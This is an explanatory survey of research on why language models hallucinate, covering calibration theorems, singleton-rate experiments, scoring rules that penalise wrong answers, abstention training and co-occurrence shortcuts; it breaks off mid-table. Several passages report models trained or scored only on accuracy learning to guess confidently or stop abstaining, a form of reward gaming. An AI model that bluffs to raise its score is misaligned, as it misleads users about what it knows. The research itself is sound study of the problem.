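Tests by OpenAI offer some support for the claim that pretraining produces calibrated models. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often they were right, but the match was worse afterwards. However, Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that their theory needs calibration on freely written statements, which is not the same as calibration on multiple-choice questions.

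### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 shows that models make errors when they cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones, but it does not identify when they will be unable to. One case is a fact that follows no pattern. For example, knowing the birthdays of 80 people does not help anyone work out the birthday of another. Kalai and colleagues model such facts by giving each question one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. In the training text, a question may be followed by its answer or by "I don't know".

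A model can memorize the answers it has seen, so its errors depend on how often people ask about facts that were missing from its training text. Statisticians estimate the share of such questions with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a sample has 1,000 examples, 200 of which occur only once. An example removed at random has a 20% chance of not appearing among the other 999. A newly drawn example has about the same chance of not appearing in the sample.

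Kalai and Vempala first used this estimate to set a lower bound on hallucination. Theorem 3 extends their bound to prompts and to "I don't know" responses. It uses the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. A rate of 20% therefore means 20% of examples, not 20% of people. With a probability of at least 99%,

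error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

The proof, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper, uses the fact that training cannot depend on answers missing from the text. It can therefore treat an unseen birthday as if it were chosen at random after training. By then the model has accepted some dates and rejected others, and each date is equally likely to be the right one. When the model has to tell the true date from a random false one, it is right half the time on average. Theorem 2 doubles this 50% misclassification rate, so the error rate is close to the share of unseen facts, which the singleton rate estimates. The term 2/|E| comes from the two valid responses to each question. The term with N allows for chance, including the gap between the singleton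 rate and the true share of unseen facts.

For birthdays with a singleton rate of 20% and no calibration error, the minimum error rate depends heavily on the amount of training data. With 100,000 examples, the term with N subtracts 33 percentage points, which is more than the singleton rate, so the theorem gives no useful minimum. With a million examples, the model must be wrong at least 7.7% of the time, and with a billion, at least 18.9%. Kalai and colleagues' summary that 20% singletons imply at least 20% hallucinations is therefore an approximation that applies to very large training sets.

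The bound cannot be much higher than this, because a simple calibrated model described in the supplement has an error rate of at most about 20.0% with a billion examples. The model memorizes every answer it has seen. On other questions, it outputs "I don't know" as often as the text source does and otherwise guesses at random.

The singleton rate helps explain why models make more mistakes about some facts than others. Countries' capitals appear many times in training text, so their singleton rate is at or near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. The birthday of someone who is not famous may appear only in a single obituary.

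References to publications don't fit this explanation. Authors, universities and search indexes all list them, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models are notorious for inventing them. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a minimum rate of false statements and does not rule out other causes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else it has to learn. A database built from the same training text would not have this problem.

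### When a model cannot represent the pattern

Errors also occur when the information is in the training text but the model is too simple to use it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, a type dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. Suppose it must complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The previous two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model gives "her mind" the same probability, q, in each. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, for an average error rate of 50% whatever the value of q.

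Theorem 4 covers this kind of failure when each prompt has one correct answer among at least C choices:

error rate ≥ 2 · (1 − 1/C) · opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. For the trigram model, C is 2 and opt is 50%, which again gives an error rate of at least 50%. This bound has no calibration term, so changing the model's confidence cannot remove the error. Using a model that takes in more words can remove it, and a transformer handles these sentences correctly. Counting letters is a more recent example of this kind of error, since models receive tokens rather than letters.

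The two causes need different remedies. A better architecture can't supply a birthday that the training text never mentioned, while a trigram model would still be unable to choose between "her" and "his" if it were trained on more text. Kalai and colleagues list other causes, such as falsehoods in the training text, unfamiliar kinds of question, and problems that would take too much computation to solve.

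### Experiments that vary the singleton rate

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, ran the first controlled tests of the prediction. They began with very simple models that generate each item in a record based only on the item before it. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, so a model could attach a real film to a director from another record. Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by repeating some records more than others, while keeping the training set at 10,000 records. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

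This increase is half as large as we would expect from the singleton rate alone. It is still compatible with the theory because the bound subtracts calibration error, which also rose. But Miao and Kearns used the bound as a guide and did not strictly check the inequality, so their results support the predicted direction better than the exact size.

They then trained four small transformers, two T5 models and two GPT-2 models, on invented biographies that gave details such as a person's birth date, home town and employer. The models again hallucinated less when the singleton rate was lower.

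The theory also implies that a model with worse calibration can hallucinate less. To test this, Miao and Kearns repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. In the smaller T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28%, calibration got worse and hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it kept improving slowly.

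In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, but repetition at the start of training reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theorem doesn't explain this difference, since it gives only a minimum error rate. Miao and Kearns also warn that models may generate the repeated facts too often. The journal that published their paper lists Kalai and Vempala as the paper's reviewers, so tests by other groups are especially useful.

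One such test used larger and more recent models. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's Gemma 3 12B to name a material from its chemical elements, properties and crystal structure. Each first-stage training set had 10,000 examples, but the share of examples whose combination of elements occurred only once ranged from 0% to 100%.

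The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on materials from the same database that were not in its training data. As the singleton rate rose, it gave more wrong formulas but also more correct ones that were new to it. Both models also correctly named more of the materials added to the database after the researchers collected the training data. The number of wrong formulas may be somewhat too high, because the researchers marked a formula wrong if it didn't exactly match the recorded material, even if it was for another material that met the requirements.

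A training set with more singletons usually contains more different combinations of elements, which could explain the result. Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore repeated the test with exactly 5,000 combinations in every training set, and correct new formulas still became more common as the singleton rate rose. When gpt-oss-20b went through its second-stage training data three or five times instead of once, calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and correct new formulas no longer became more common. This fits the theory, in which the singleton rate predicts a model's output only if the model is well calibrated.

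*PhantomBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary pretrained models, which make up more about concepts that are rarer in their training text and treat nonexistent concepts much like rare ones. However, rare concepts may also be harder in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that controls the training text.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

A model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration. In the example with 100 birthdays, the model makes no errors if it answers "I don't know" in the 20% of cases where it would have guessed. All its output is then above the threshold, but the same statements make up only 80% of the text source, which never contains "I don't know". So δ is 20%, and the bound falls below zero. But the model predicts new text less well, because it assigns no probability to the 20 birthdays it has not seen.

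Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. They give the example of a system that has a fixed set of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and Vempala also warn against reading their own result as proof that hallucination is inevitable in general. In a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that post-training could in principle reduce it to zero.

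Adding "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to prevent false statements. Theorem 3 already allows for such responses, and a calibrated model learns to give them about as often as the text does. But these responses reflect what the text's writers did not know, which may have little to do with what the model does not know.

Other researchers have argued for different reasons that hallucination is inevitable. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes proofs that no computer program can check the truth of every statement or learn every true function. Kalai and colleagues' example is compatible with these proofs, because a system that cannot answer every question correctly can still decline the ones it can't answer.

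Other theoretical work is about how much variety a model must give up to avoid errors. The proofs concern programs that see examples of valid strings and must produce new ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that in some cases the error rate cannot fall below a certain level, however little of the language the program covers.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, argue that giving up calibration does not help if the model still makes new statements. They assume that true statements are rare and that nothing in the training text makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Under these assumptions, nearly all new statements are false, whether or not the model is calibrated. For example, an average of 364 in every 365 new statements about people's birthdays would be false. More training text would not solve the problem unless it also led the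 model to make fewer new statements. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on a model's output might solve it by supplying information that the training text lacks.

In Kalai and Vempala's original framework, a statement counts as true only if it can appear in the text source. If a model trained on Wikipedia writes a true sentence that is not in Wikipedia, that sentence counts as a hallucination. The later Theorem 1 avoids this problem because the user can decide which statements count as valid, as long as the training text contains no errors.

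Kalai and Vempala assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but they apply this only to arbitrary facts such as birthdays and exclude facts that follow from rules, such as sums. Uzunoglu and colleagues object that many scientific discoveries fit neither description, because existing data make some guesses more plausible without settling them. If each of a model's new claims has a 20% chance of being true, the model makes on average one discovery for every four hallucinations. At 50%, it makes equal numbers of each on average. Making fewer new claims would reduce both discoveries and hallucinations.

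*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) objects to treating hallucination mainly as a calibration problem. A model that represents the world incorrectly may learn to make fewer claims when its confidence is low, but this does not correct the representation. Kalai and colleagues' account partly allows for this, since it also covers models that represent a pattern badly.

Another objection is that the theory does not show how much each cause contributes in practice. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but do not separate them in experiments. This matters especially for invented references, because a low singleton rate gives little reason to expect them. The singleton theorems also cannot explain why such errors persist after post-training, when models no longer need to be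 calibrated. Kalai and colleagues attribute this persistence largely to tests that give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

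## Getting models to admit ignorance, and what it costs

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while abstaining earns none. A random guess at a birthday earns an average of only 1/365 of a point, but over thousands of questions a model that always guesses outscores an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance.

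Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. In WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. A reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6, while one that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, so "I don't know" may still score lower than a partly false answer.

Developers use such scores to choose between training methods and model versions, so a test can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on it. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the scoring rules and do not show that it made any particular model guess more. The effect is easier to see when the same scoring is used as the reward in training. In *KARL* (2026), a model rewarded only for right answers soon stopped abstaining altogether, while its accuracy kept rising.

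### Penalties for wrong answers

Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs L points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The average score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p > L/(1 + L). With L = 1, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and with L = 9 it is 90%. A model with a 60% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering at L = 1, but loses 0.6 points at L = 3 and 3 points at L = 9. With no penalty, as in ordinary scoring, the threshold is zero, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

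Giving L/(1 + L) points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer produces the same threshold. Some human exams have long used one rule or the other. No single penalty suits every question, since inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. They call a model behaviorally calibrated if it then answers only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

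### The experiment with stated scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues tested this in February 2026 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, the program returns the first answer. Otherwise it returns "I don't know". This catches many invented answers because a model that makes up a date often makes up a different one the next time.

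The researchers first asked the questions without mentioning any scoring rule. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers follows from the published scores, because the score at L = 1 is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Right, single answer | Right, two must agree | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, two must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
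| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The method lowered the accuracy of all four models. But GPT-5 gave 7 percentage points fewer right answers and 30 points fewer wrong ones, so the method improves GPT-5's score if the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. For Gemini 3 Pro, the penalty has to be slightly more than half a point.

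When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method raised every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). With a penalty of 1, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. With no penalty, the gains were small: Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 0.71 to 0.73 and GPT-5's from 0.50 to 0.51.

The gains without a penalty, however, came from a different procedure. The researchers now told the models always to guess, so they replaced the agreement check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. This shows that a second attempt can improve accuracy, not that abstaining can. A developer who cares only about accuracy would still have no reason to adopt the abstaining version, which reduces errors.

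Stating the rule also changed the models' behavior without the method. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose. They still didn't abstain enough, and at L = 3 and L = 9 all four had negative scores, so they would have done better by answering nothing.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and told them they would lose between 1 and 100 points for an error. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages about −9 points per question.

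The kind of question may explain the difference. SimpleQA mostly tests recall, and faulty reasoning may leave fewer signs of error than a failure to recall a date. The wording of the rule probably matters less. Kalai and colleagues described it as credit for abstaining, but a small check with penalties gave similar results. They acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that follows stated rules still needs a sensible default for ordinary questions.

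### Answers withheld and knowledge lost

When accuracy falls, the model may be withholding answers it can still give, or it may have lost the ability to give them. An ordinary accuracy score can't distinguish the two, but telling the model to guess can.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of questions, wrong on 20.8%, and gave no answer to 63.2%. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%. Accuracy alone would rank o4-mini higher, even though it made almost four times as many errors. When the question included a note that only correct answers would earn credit and an instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini had scored lower before only because it left questions unanswered.

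When GPT-5-mini guessed instead of abstaining, its share of right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9, so only about 9% of the additional answers were right. If a right answer earns one point, abstaining scores better whenever a wrong answer loses more than about a tenth of a point. Claude Opus 4.5 had withheld more correct answers, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess.

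Requiring two answers to agree cannot destroy knowledge, because it does not change the model's parameters. Training a model to abstain does change them, so it could cause either kind of loss.

### Avoiding all errors while covering everything true

Even a perfect learner may have to leave out some valid text to avoid producing invalid text. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a program that is given random examples from an unknown "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings. The program is also given a possibly infinite list of candidate languages that includes the right one. As the number of examples grows, it has to achieve both validity and breadth. Validity (called "consistency" in the paper) means never producing a string outside the language. Breadth means being able to produce every valid string that hasn't yet appeared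 in the examples.

A small example shows how these goals conflict. Let the strings be the positive whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them, and each of the others leaves out exactly one. If 17 hasn't appeared among the examples, it may be invalid or it may just not have come up yet. If a number is missing from the language, a program that never excludes unseen numbers will always be able to produce it. A program that always excludes the smallest unseen number will eventually exclude the missing number if there is one, but if there isn't, it will always exclude a valid number.

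Kalavasis and colleagues prove that no program in a broad class can meet both goals if valid examples alone are not enough to identify the right candidate. A program that met both would eventually be able to produce exactly the strings of the right language, apart from those already seen. Checking which strings it can produce would then identify the language, which is impossible by assumption. Work on language learning since the 1960s has shown that valid examples alone are not enough for most interesting infinite lists of candidates.

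The proof assumes that one can compute whether the program can produce a given string. This holds for any program that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, so the result covers language models, including those connected to tools such as a code interpreter.

Both goals are strict. A model fails on validity if it gives even a tiny probability to one invalid string, and on breadth if it leaves out a single valid one. A standard model gives every token some probability, so it fails on validity unless the sampling program cuts off unlikely tokens. The cautious program in the example leaves out only one number at a time, so the theorem does not show that the loss of breadth has to be large.

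*Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) measures the loss by putting the valid strings in a fixed order and calculating what share of them the program eventually produces. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation*, report that for any list of candidate languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some program eventually stops making errors and still covers at least half of the language. No program can guarantee more, because it may not repeat the examples it is given, and those examples can make up the other half. By this measure, avoiding errors reduces the coverage a program can guarantee by almost nothing.

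But an average over the whole language can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei also order the strings so that related ones are close together, and examine how well a program covers every long stretch. For some lists of candidates, any program that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily long stretches almost uncovered. Similarly, a model might cover most subjects well but produce almost nothing on one. These are worst-case results, and nobody has shown that they apply to human language.

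Tolerating errors does not always let a program cover more of a language. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* describes a collection of languages for which a program can stop making errors but covers a zero share of the language. Making more errors, however many, does not raise that share. The languages in this collection cannot be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one, so Kleinberg and Wei's guarantee does not apply.

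The conflict disappears if the program also sees invalid strings labeled as invalid. In the example, it can then keep each number until a label rules it out. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that this makes both goals achievable for every numbered list of candidates, and see the result as an argument for feedback in post-training. Their guarantee assumes an ever-growing supply of labeled examples. Their programs may also produce any valid string, whereas a chatbot asked a particular question can often avoid an error only by saying "I don't know".

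### Training that rewards abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues built the penalty into reinforcement learning, training a separate model for each penalty size L. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −L. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model trained without a penalty was right on 88.6% of the problems and wrong on 11.4%. With L = 1, the model was right on 87.6% and wrong on 6.25%, so the penalty cut errors by almost half and right answers by one percentage point.

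Larger penalties lead to the loss of many more right answers. With L = 10, the model was wrong on only 2.75% of problems, but it abstained on 34% and was right on about 63%. Compared with L = 1, its share of right answers fell by about 25 percentage points, while its share of wrong answers fell by 3.5 points. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

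A smaller model trained on logic puzzles abstained on every puzzle when the penalty for a wrong answer was 20. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, when it still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. It had probably not lost the ability to solve the easier puzzles, because it would have been unlikely to regain that ability while training still penalized errors so heavily.

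Repeating declined puzzles gives further evidence that these models withhold answers they can produce. When Mohamadi and colleagues repeated each puzzle that the L = 1 model had declined, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. The model trained without a penalty got about 84% right in a single attempt. Part of the gain must come from the extra attempts, but they report that repeating the question also beat a majority vote among many answers and used less computation.

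Other results confirm that the size of the reward matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers, across several models and datasets. In *KARL*, fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 made abstention rise rapidly while accuracy fell.

The training algorithm helps explain that failure. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to each question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always get above-average rewards, so training reinforces abstaining. This can happen even on questions the model might have learned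 to answer.

The same division makes it hard to train one model that adapts to different penalties. Suppose a group has six abstentions and two wrong answers. With a penalty of L = 1, the rewards are 0 and −1, and each wrong answer gets an adjusted value of −1.73. With L = 9, the rewards are 0 and −9, but the adjusted value is still −1.73, so the model receives the same correction whatever penalty the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) found that most groups had only one or two different rewards, so most of the information about the penalty was lost. This explains why a model trained earlier by other researchers ignored the stated target.

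He and colleagues removed the division. Large penalties could then dominate training, so they gradually scaled down the rewards for high values of the target p, the minimum accuracy the user asks for on the questions the model chooses to answer. This scaling leaves the threshold for answering unchanged. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a four-billion-parameter model went from abstaining on about 19% of questions to about 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

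The model therefore responded to the target but fell short of the higher one by about nine percentage points, so it was still overconfident. Multiplying the averages suggests that the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from roughly 55% to 41%. Most of this drop probably comes from withheld answers, since the same model gave more right answers when the target was low. He and colleagues also report that the model largely kept its general capabilities compared with one trained on ordinary right-or-wrong rewards.

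### How to read published hallucination rates

Two tests can give very different hallucination rates for the same behavior, because they divide the number of wrong answers by different totals. The website Live in the Future reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 57% on AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis. That was the highest accuracy recorded on the test up to then, but the model's hallucination rate was nearly 90%. The test calculates this rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. As a share of all questions, its wrong answers come to somewhat less than 39%.

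The table applies both ways of counting to the SimpleQA results from Kalai and colleagues, without the agreement method or a stated scoring rule. Figures for the first four models are approximate because they come from rounded scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, among questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
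| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 21% | 63% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 21% | 77% | 3% | 97% |

Of the four large models, Gemini 3 Pro gave the fewest wrong answers but has the highest rate in the last column. It answered more questions correctly than the others but almost never abstained on the rest. The share of wrong answers among all questions is more useful for estimating how often a model will mislead someone on similar questions. The last column is a better measure of whether a model abstains when it should.

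Test settings also affect these rates. In figures that Kalai and colleagues quote from OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5, the mini model abstained on 52% of SimpleQA questions and got 26% wrong. In their own run, it abstained on 63% and got 21% wrong. All these rates are for models released by April 2026, and developers have since released newer ones. The rates also come from short questions with a single right answer, so they do not measure how often a model makes things up in a long reply.

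Some benchmarks instead report the calibration error of a model's stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues warn against treating that error as a hallucination rate. A model that answers every question falsely with 0% stated confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right but states 0% confidence has the largest error possible.

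## When familiar wording stands in for facts

A model gives some wrong answers every time, so repeating the question does not expose them. These answers often name something that frequently appears with the question's subject in the training text.

### How an association lowers the loss

Veldania is an invented country whose largest city is Port Arlen and whose capital is Tessel. In this example, when a sentence mentions Veldania and then one of its cities, the city is Port Arlen 90% of the time and Tessel 10% of the time. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 city names has an average loss of 6.91 nats on the city's name. A model that has learned only how often each city appears with Veldania has a loss of 0.33 nats. If the rest of the sentence always makes clear which city it is about, a model that also uses words such as "capital" can reduce the loss to zero, but the association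 alone provides 95% of the total reduction.

When asked for the capital of Veldania, the model that has learned only to associate the country with Port Arlen gives that city a probability of 90%. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's predictions match the training text for each prompt. Since that text normally continues "The capital of Veldania is" with "Tessel", fully minimizing the loss would favor Tessel. The model makes the error because it has not reached that minimum.

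A model that has learned only part of the relation may still give the wrong answer. Suppose it treats the word "capital" as five times as likely in a sentence about Tessel as in one about Port Arlen. By Bayes' rule, the odds of 9 to 1 for Port Arlen shrink to 9 to 5, so Port Arlen still has a probability of 64%. The right answer, Tessel, becomes more probable only if the word favors it by more than 9 to 1.

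Sometimes learning the relation does not help a model lower its training loss. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, further trained Meta's LLaMA 3 8B on made-up facts such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", each worded in ten ways. The model then answered every direct question correctly, but it gave the city almost the same probability after "is not" as after "is". All the training sentences stated the facts directly, so the model could reach the lowest possible loss by predicting "Copperton" whenever "Andoria" and "capital" appeared. Its accuracy was only 38.8% on questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for.

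Models trained to predict the next token can move beyond associations. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025), models trained on child-directed speech at first relied on how often words occurred together, but their later improvements no longer followed those counts.

### Recall of rare facts

Models usually recall common facts better than rare ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that, across models and disciplines, models invented authors less often for papers with more citations. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics and scored the references from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. Of these models, 37 tended to score higher on topics with more publications. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did best overall, scored 0.90 on climate change (about 1.2 million publications)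 and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas (32 publications).

This helps explain invented references, which the singleton rate could not. A reference can appear in several places and still be too rare for a model to recall. Part of the gap exists for the simpler reason that a model can list the ten most famous publications on climate change, while a narrow topic offers few to choose from. Among 16 open models, parameter count explained 42% of the variation in scores, and the number of publications explained a further 18%.

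Accuracy seems to depend most on how often the subject appears together with the answer. *LMEnt* (2025) found that this count tracked accuracy better than the subject's popularity. This may explain an exception in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which had models assign standard codes to medical terms and found that a concept's frequency hardly predicted errors. The researchers estimated frequency from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, but a model needs to have seen the concept together with its code.

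In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) tested whether seeing a fact more often in training makes a model more accurate about it. They counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% with about ten such documents to more than 55% with about 10,000. People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not harder in general.

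The researchers then deleted all such documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the training text, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model with and without the deleted documents. The deletion greatly reduced accuracy on questions that many documents had covered. Because the objective and the network stayed the same, the experiment isolates the effect of the text. It does not show whether another objective would let a model learn from fewer documents.

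A fact that a model fails to recall may still be stored in its parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that frontier models encode rare facts almost as often as popular ones but have much more trouble recalling them. Reasoning before answering recovers few such facts in at least one smaller model, Google's Gemma-4-12B. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), reasoning raised the share of English test facts that the model knew from 10.0% to 11.7%, while about 75% remained unknown.

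### When a familiar answer beats a known fact

Models also give familiar wrong answers even when they can recall the right facts. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled out one of them, and asked models to choose. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models got between 2.5% and 37% of the 2,925 questions wrong. In many of these cases, the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

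Everyday questions can cause the same problem. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models recommend walking, although the car has to get there too. Short distances are usually associated with walking. On 500 everyday questions with a similar trap, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to associations that are frequent in pretraining text, but error rates alone cannot confirm the cause. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *When the Wrong Key Wins* by further training three open models on facts about 50 pairs of fictional people. The more often one of two competing facts appeared, the more the models' later answers shifted towards it. The effect was about ten times as strong in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. They varied only the training text, so the result again concerns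 the text and not the objective.

A program can answer many factual questions correctly just by counting how often words appear in the same documents. In *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Kang and Choi (2023) had GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, complete sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They compared it with a program that chose, from a list of suitable answers, the one that appeared with the subject in the most training documents. Both got about 60% right.

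In 38% of GPT-J's errors, its answer appeared with the subject more often than the right answer did. For example, it named Google as the owner of Bell Labs. Google appeared with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, while Nokia, the right answer, appeared with it in 1,744. The share reached 95% for the rarest right answers, but this figure means less than it seems, because almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does.

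### Sentence patterns

The grammatical pattern of a sentence can also trigger an answer. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) further trained OLMo 2 models on 21,606 examples in which each kind of fact, such as a person's birthplace or a work's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 94% with the original wording and 93% when antonyms changed the meaning but kept the pattern. The score fell to 40% when the researchers used the pattern of a different kind of fact, and to 13% when they put random words in the original pattern, so grammar alone was not enough to trigger the answers.

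The shortcut was unusually useful here because the training sentences stated only that two things were related. Apart from the names themselves, the grammatical pattern was the main clue to the kind of answer required. The experiment shows that a model can learn such a pattern from training text that contains it, but it did not compare training objectives. Ordinary text also rarely ties grammar to subject matter so closely.

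Shaib and colleagues also looked for the effect in models they had not trained. They replaced words with synonyms in prompts that asked the models to judge sentiment. GPT-4o scored 69% on the reworded prompts whose original versions it had answered correctly and 36% on the others. Sorting the prompts this way would produce some gap even without a grammatical shortcut. The researchers could not confirm that GPT-4o had been trained on these prompts, and they tested no reasoning models.

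### Popular misconceptions

Some familiar answers are widely shared beliefs. TruthfulQA, a test from 2021, has 817 questions, mostly about common misconceptions in areas such as health, law and finance. *HalluLens* (2025) recounts that larger models tended to be less truthful on it. In an example from *DISCO* (2025), models asked which company makes the objectively best razor "a man can get" often answer "Gillette", probably because of its advertising slogans.

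A model that predicts text better also predicts popular errors better, as in the earlier example where 70% of the texts gave a false answer. The 2021 result fits this explanation, but the comparison varied model size, not the text or the objective, so it cannot separate their effects.

TruthfulQA scores are now hard to interpret. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) notes evidence that training data has been contaminated with test questions, so a high score may come from memorized answers. The test's creators have also removed outdated questions and now recommend a two-choice format with one right and one wrong answer. Random guessing scores 50% in that format, so the results are not comparable with those from 2021.

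### Believable conclusions

A conclusion can be false and still follow from its premises. "All mammals can fly" and "whales are mammals" imply that whales can fly. People tend to reject valid arguments like this one and to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) measured the same bias in 14 models. On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The table shows six of the models.

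| Model | Accuracy when logic and belief agree | Accuracy when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% |
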